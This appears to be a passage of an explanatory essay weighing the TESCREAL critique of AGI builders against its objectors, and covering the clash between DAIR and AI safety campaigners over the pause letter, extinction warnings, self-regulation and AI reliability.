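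They also say that the prejudices of the old eugenicists are still widespread in these circles. In messages from 1996, leading members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Some prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Carla Cremer, a former Effective Altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with a normal IQ of 100. This evidence is damning for the people concerned, but it does not show how common such attitudes are among the thousands of others in these movements, or whether they are more common there than elsewhere.

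The last link is money. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set up to work on superhuman AI. Thiel and Elon Musk backed DeepMind early on, and joined Altman and others in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. The Effective Altruist funder Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known Effective Altruist billionaire.

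Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AGI harms people alive now. It relies on badly paid data workers, and on the kind of models and datasets Gebru had already criticised at Google: models that use a lot of energy, and huge datasets that are poorly documented. LAION-5B, a dataset of 5 billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. The race also harms smaller companies. An executive at the translation start-up Lesan said investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although their models performed poorly in Ethiopian languages. Gebru and Torres also argue that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets a company call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products.

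Commercial motives can explain most of these harms without a special ideology. A company that cared only about selling the best chatbot would have the same reasons to hire cheap labour and collect images without looking at them.

### Does the history discredit the goal?

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, partly to study heredity, and nobody thinks correlation is therefore false or wicked. If AGI would cure diseases, Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society is no reason to give up the cures.

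The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* makes the related objection that anyone can group something they dislike with several bad things, so an argument of this form could discredit anything. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' genealogical approach to their own views, tracing their complaints about secular religion to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

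Gebru and Torres also make a better argument, which these objections don't defeat. They say that the old prejudices persist and affect what companies build, and an investigator can use history to decide where to look for their effects. A medical researcher might likewise check a formula for racial bias after learning that its inventor believed in racial hierarchy. But the case then rests on whether the investigator finds that AI systems harm marginalised people today. Such harm would be an objection to the systems regardless of their builders' intellectual ancestry, and without it the ancestry would hardly matter.

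### One movement or several?

Writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to Effective Altruism, Ozy Brennan concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet they share assumptions most people would find strange, such as that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

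Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. An Effective Altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in living forever. Torres also emphasizes thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that it is better to torture one person for 50 years than to let an unimaginably large number of people get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases like this all the time, and that Torres has little evidence that anyone acts on them. Many longtermists regard arguments that rely on tiny probabilities as a paradox to be solved, and the large Effective Altruist funders divide their money between present and future people.

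According to Brennan, the real disagreement is factual. People who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change. Brennan is mostly right. If the chance were only 1%, the expected deaths among people now alive would be about 80 million, and nobody needs longtermism or transhumanism to care about that. Philosophy matters more when the chance is tiny, because then only the vast number of possible future people can make the risk a priority.

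Brennan says the essay is mostly about Torres, who has written far more on the subject, so some of its best points don't apply to the First Monday paper. Torres has called elsewhere for people to slow or halt technological innovation. Brennan answers that half of all children used to die before age 15, and that premature babies depend on machines. Gebru does not call for such a halt or slowdown. She and Torres ask in the paper for well-defined systems that put people's safety first, and DAIR supports people who build them.

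Some transhumanists object from the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, argue in the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* that the acronym lumps together philosophies that contradict one another. They were still disputing it on the podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?* (Bungacast, 2025). Calling the critique a conspiracy theory is unfair to the extent that the shared memberships and donations are public record. But Hughes and Sennesh are good evidence that a person can be a transhumanist without sharing the politics of Thiel or Musk.

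Critics of AGI can also make the goal look more uniform than it is. Gebru and Torres's engineering argument relies on the fact that the builders of AGI cannot agree on what they are building, but their argument about ideas works best if the builders want much the same thing.

They write that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and that some people may not notice how close their own views are. But they argue that the ideologies drive the race through the people who set its goals and fund it. At least one of those people, Andreessen, accepted the label, perhaps as a joke. Truthdig reported that his Twitter profile described him for a while as a "TESCREAList".

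The claim fits the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic quite well. Believers started or funded all three, so ideology probably helped start the race. The claim fits the later race less well, since ideology need not be what keeps it going. Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, about 14 times what Anthropic had raised in its first year, and the success of ChatGPT is enough to explain that investment.

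### Later research

Several researchers have since studied how AI executives talk. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled sentences as expressing or resisting excessive trust in technology, then compared the totals for each text. The dominant story combined promises of utopia with claims that progress is inevitable, and it became more common after the launch of ChatGPT. The executives also differed widely, and increasingly so over time. Pérez-Urbina was testing his own concept rather than TESCREAL, and did not try to trace anyone's ideas to eugenics. His results support what Gebru and Torres say about utopian language, but they are evidence against the idea that AI executives share a single creed.

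*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) is a close reading of two essays, one of them by Altman. He writes that the path to AI began when people learned to "melt sand" into computer chips. This description makes a series of business decisions look like a natural process. Two essays can illustrate this style of thinking, but they can't show how widespread it is.

Other critics of AGI do not rely on the eugenics thesis. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites Gebru and Torres but does not test the thesis. One of its 16 authors is Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former Google colleague. They argue that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, partly because it creates an illusion of consensus about what they are all working towards. They want researchers to name specific goals, pursue several approaches at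 once and include more disciplines and communities. This is close to Gebru and Torres's engineering argument.

Silva and Oduro, by contrast, assume the descent from eugenics and test whether AI safety research pays attention to harm suffered by Black people. They used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers in the final year. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

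Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which put most research on social bias under ethics. They therefore also looked at the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category, and found that only three described racial harm as a safety problem. The neglect seems real, but it is weak evidence of eugenic origins because an ordinary division of labour between two fields would produce the same pattern.

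Silva and Oduro counted just 28 papers, or 1.3%, on dangerous capabilities, biological risks, deceptive models and methods of controlling them. This fits poorly with the thesis that visions of apocalypse drive safety research, since one would then expect many papers about apocalypse. The true share may be higher because some of this work appears outside conferences. Most of the conference papers were about how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave.

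## Why do DAIR and the AI safety community clash?

DAIR objects more to what the AI safety community tells the public, and to who funds its work, than to technical papers of this kind. Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* in Wired in 2022, a few weeks after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. She argued that Effective Altruists had steered AI research towards their own concerns and had helped start a race to build harmful systems in the name of preventing harm.

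### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to force them to stop.

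Besides the pause, the signatories wanted outside experts to audit shared safety rules, new regulators to oversee AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power, according to the full text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). They also asked for watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. They wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A few signatures, such as Xi Jinping's, were fake.

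The letter's first footnote cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The paper's four listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, replied through DAIR on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with "a number of recommendations", including watermarking, which they said they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals.

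They named three present dangers instead, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and a few people gaining too much power. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers. The four wanted a different direction for AI development rather than the change of speed a pause would bring, and they objected to treating it as a path "where our only choice is how fast to run".

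Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Reuters that citing researchers only meant claiming that they endorsed that particular sentence. But the sentence was about the risks of AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", which the four deny LLMs have, so the citation was wrong even by his standard. The institute had a better answer on present harms, because its list of frequently asked questions already acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power.

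Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Unlike the pause letter, the statement called for no specific action, which made it easy for the head of an AI company to sign. Bender compared these executives to a Scooby-Doo villain, who frightens people with a monster so that they don't notice what he is doing. Her comparison doesn't fit all the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, also signed, and he had just left Google to criticise the industry freely.

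### Gebru's interviews in 2026

Gebru's position has changed little since then. In her August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, she talked about bias in training data and called even Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male". She returned to the programme on 1 October for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where she said that Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves.

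Gebru gave her fullest account of the motive in November, in a podcast interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. She interprets such warnings as saying that only the right people should build AGI, an interpretation she and Torres had already argued for in their paper.

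In the same interview, Gebru said that OpenAI and Anthropic had played up the danger because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She added that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Her explanation is hard to test because it fits both decisions, but people can test whether the warnings have the effects that she and her colleagues describe.

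### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Bender and Hanna argued for focusing on present harms in their 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing. People outside DAIR make the same complaint. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that framing AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons.

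*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether this happens to individual readers. Its three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some people read five news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, each with a few lines of text. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, or how serious they would be. In the last experiment, they rated all three.

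The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably chance.

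These experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't displace people's other worries. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, and DAIR's complaint is largely about institutions, where a legislator may have time for only one AI bill or a foundation may have money for only one programme. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

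In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to answer some of these arguments. They are not neutral, since Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, but they set out the distraction argument premise by premise and checked each one. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also concede that some distraction is possible, since removing prejudice from a dataset may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

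Their examples show that politicians can attend to both kinds of harm, but not that they gave present harms as much attention as they would have otherwise. The examples are also dated, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The evidence on money and research is thin too. The Ford Foundation made another large grant to DAIR less than three months after the extinction statement, and has given it more since. That makes a collapse in funding for AI ethics look unlikely, but nobody knows what DAIR would have received without the statement. Safety papers overtook ethics papers at the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, but few of those safety papers were about catastrophe, so talk of extinction may have had little to do with the change.

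Even a proven trade-off would not settle the argument, which again depends on how likely the disaster is. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. If that figure is roughly right, the subject deserves some attention, even if that takes attention from other problems. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a response to critics who want to set extinction aside, sums up this view. If the chance is close to zero, as Gebru believes, any attention is wasted, even if it distracts no one.

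### Do the warnings help companies escape regulation?

Gebru told Democracy Now! that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. She thinks AI companies talk about superintelligence so that politicians will let them write special rules, even though courts could hold them liable under existing laws.

She had a recent example in the accord that Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, two days before the interview, with Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them, and have a board committee at each company read the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

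The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means that no court can enforce it. He told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law at some point.

The accord is strong evidence that the companies prefer self-regulation and can get it, but weaker evidence that they got it because of warnings about extinction. Trump called the meeting to address Americans' fears about AI in general, and many communities were already fighting data centres for more ordinary reasons.

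Safety groups have also campaigned for laws that the companies did not want. One was SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, pay for outside audits and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker terms and, after amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

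Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly two years before the accord. He said it could burden California's companies and overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

So Gebru's charge fits the companies much better than the safety groups. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, but the next year his company opposed a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, while the statement's organisers supported it. Musk, whom Gebru often names as a culprit, complicates this division because he also supported the bill.

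Swoboda and colleagues argue that frightening politicians would be a strange way to avoid regulation, because it risks stricter laws. Tobacco and energy companies instead played down the dangers of their products. This is a good reply to the idea that executives invented the danger as a trick. It is less convincing against a simpler version of Gebru's charge, that executives accept the general warning because it makes them look responsible, then resist any particular law. OpenAI's record on SB 1047 fits that version well.

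### Do companies sell unreliable systems as superintelligent?

The term "artificial intelligence" began partly as branding. Bender and Hanna describe in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* how the mathematician John McCarthy needed a name for a 1956 workshop that would bring together several kinds of researcher and keep out a rival who led the neighbouring field of cybernetics. They think hype has accompanied the research ever since.

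In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna apply this to the present boom. They argue that hospitals, schools, newsrooms and police forces are adopting products sold as AI that are unreliable, unjust or don't work, and that the hype hides the exploitation behind the products and the power their makers gain. The book is also a guide to resisting AI at work and elsewhere. In *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, they encourage readers to ask whose interests the hype serves.

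Gebru also told Scientific American in June 2026 that AI research had become "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that researchers were testing models on the same data used to train them. A model trained on a test's answers can score well without being able to solve the problems.

This cannot explain the most striking results of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns problems that computers can solve approximately in a reasonable time but, as far as anyone knows, not exactly. Suppose a museum wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice as many guards as necessary. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even a slightly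 better result is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

No model could have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one before. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so it wasn't just fluent nonsense. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. It is still an open philosophical question whether a system that can do this understands what it writes. But anyone who took the "Stochastic Parrots" paper to mean that LLMs could only recombine what people had already written was wrong about what LLMs would be able to do.

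The same systems still make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, collects 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the errors were in visual perception. The exam uses questions that some model had already got wrong, so these models would fail less often on ordinary easy questions. Even so, failing one easy question in seven at least some of the time would be unacceptable in a job such as nursing.

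These findings are compatible because mathematicians can check a proof. An AI system can fail a thousand times before it proves a theorem, and Lean, a proof-checking program, will reject every failure. A hospital that uses a model to read scans, or a police force that uses one to match faces, has no such program to catch the errors. Bender and Hanna's warning therefore still applies where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, which are often the settings they write about. Gebru's description of the systems as "faulty, unreliable" is also partly right.

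It is no longer tenable to dismiss AI as only hype, because a system that settles a famous open problem is not a fraud. Companies that call their models powerful are telling the truth, though they would be wrong to call them "all-knowing", which is how Gebru characterises their sales pitch. Politicians have been less careful with such descriptions than mathematicians. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump has instructed government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

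Many AI safety researchers would agree with Gebru that AI systems are unreliable, and that is why they are alarmed. Even a weak system can ruin an innocent person's life if it is unreliable and the police trust it, and a powerful unreliable system could do much more harm.

### Common ground

Gebru and the signatories of the pause letter have agreed about self-regulation from the beginning. Two months after the letter, Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying that without outside pressure "companies are not just going to self-regulate". Both sides want outsiders to be able to see what the companies are doing, and want companies to pay for the harm they cause. They favor different means, which a government could combine. Gebru stresses existing laws, while the letter's signatories wanted new regulators and controls on computing power.

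Some scholars have tried to bring the two sides closer. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects the common definition of the field by catastrophic risk and argues against any sharp boundary between catastrophes and other harms. Under a definition this broad, much of DAIR's work would count as safety research.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two concerns by examining how existing AI could worsen familiar threats to humanity. Co-author Shiri Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI could influence decisions about climate change or nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. The pause letter also cited this paper. Like Gebru, Dori-Hacohen disagreed with how the letter used her work, although she accepted some of its points.

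Safety campaigners also have a practical reason to move towards DAIR's subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public becomes more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who take this advice will discuss harms much closer to the ones DAIR studies. They may still overlook data workers, the people DAIR knows best, since none of the pause letter's many recommendations dealt with them.
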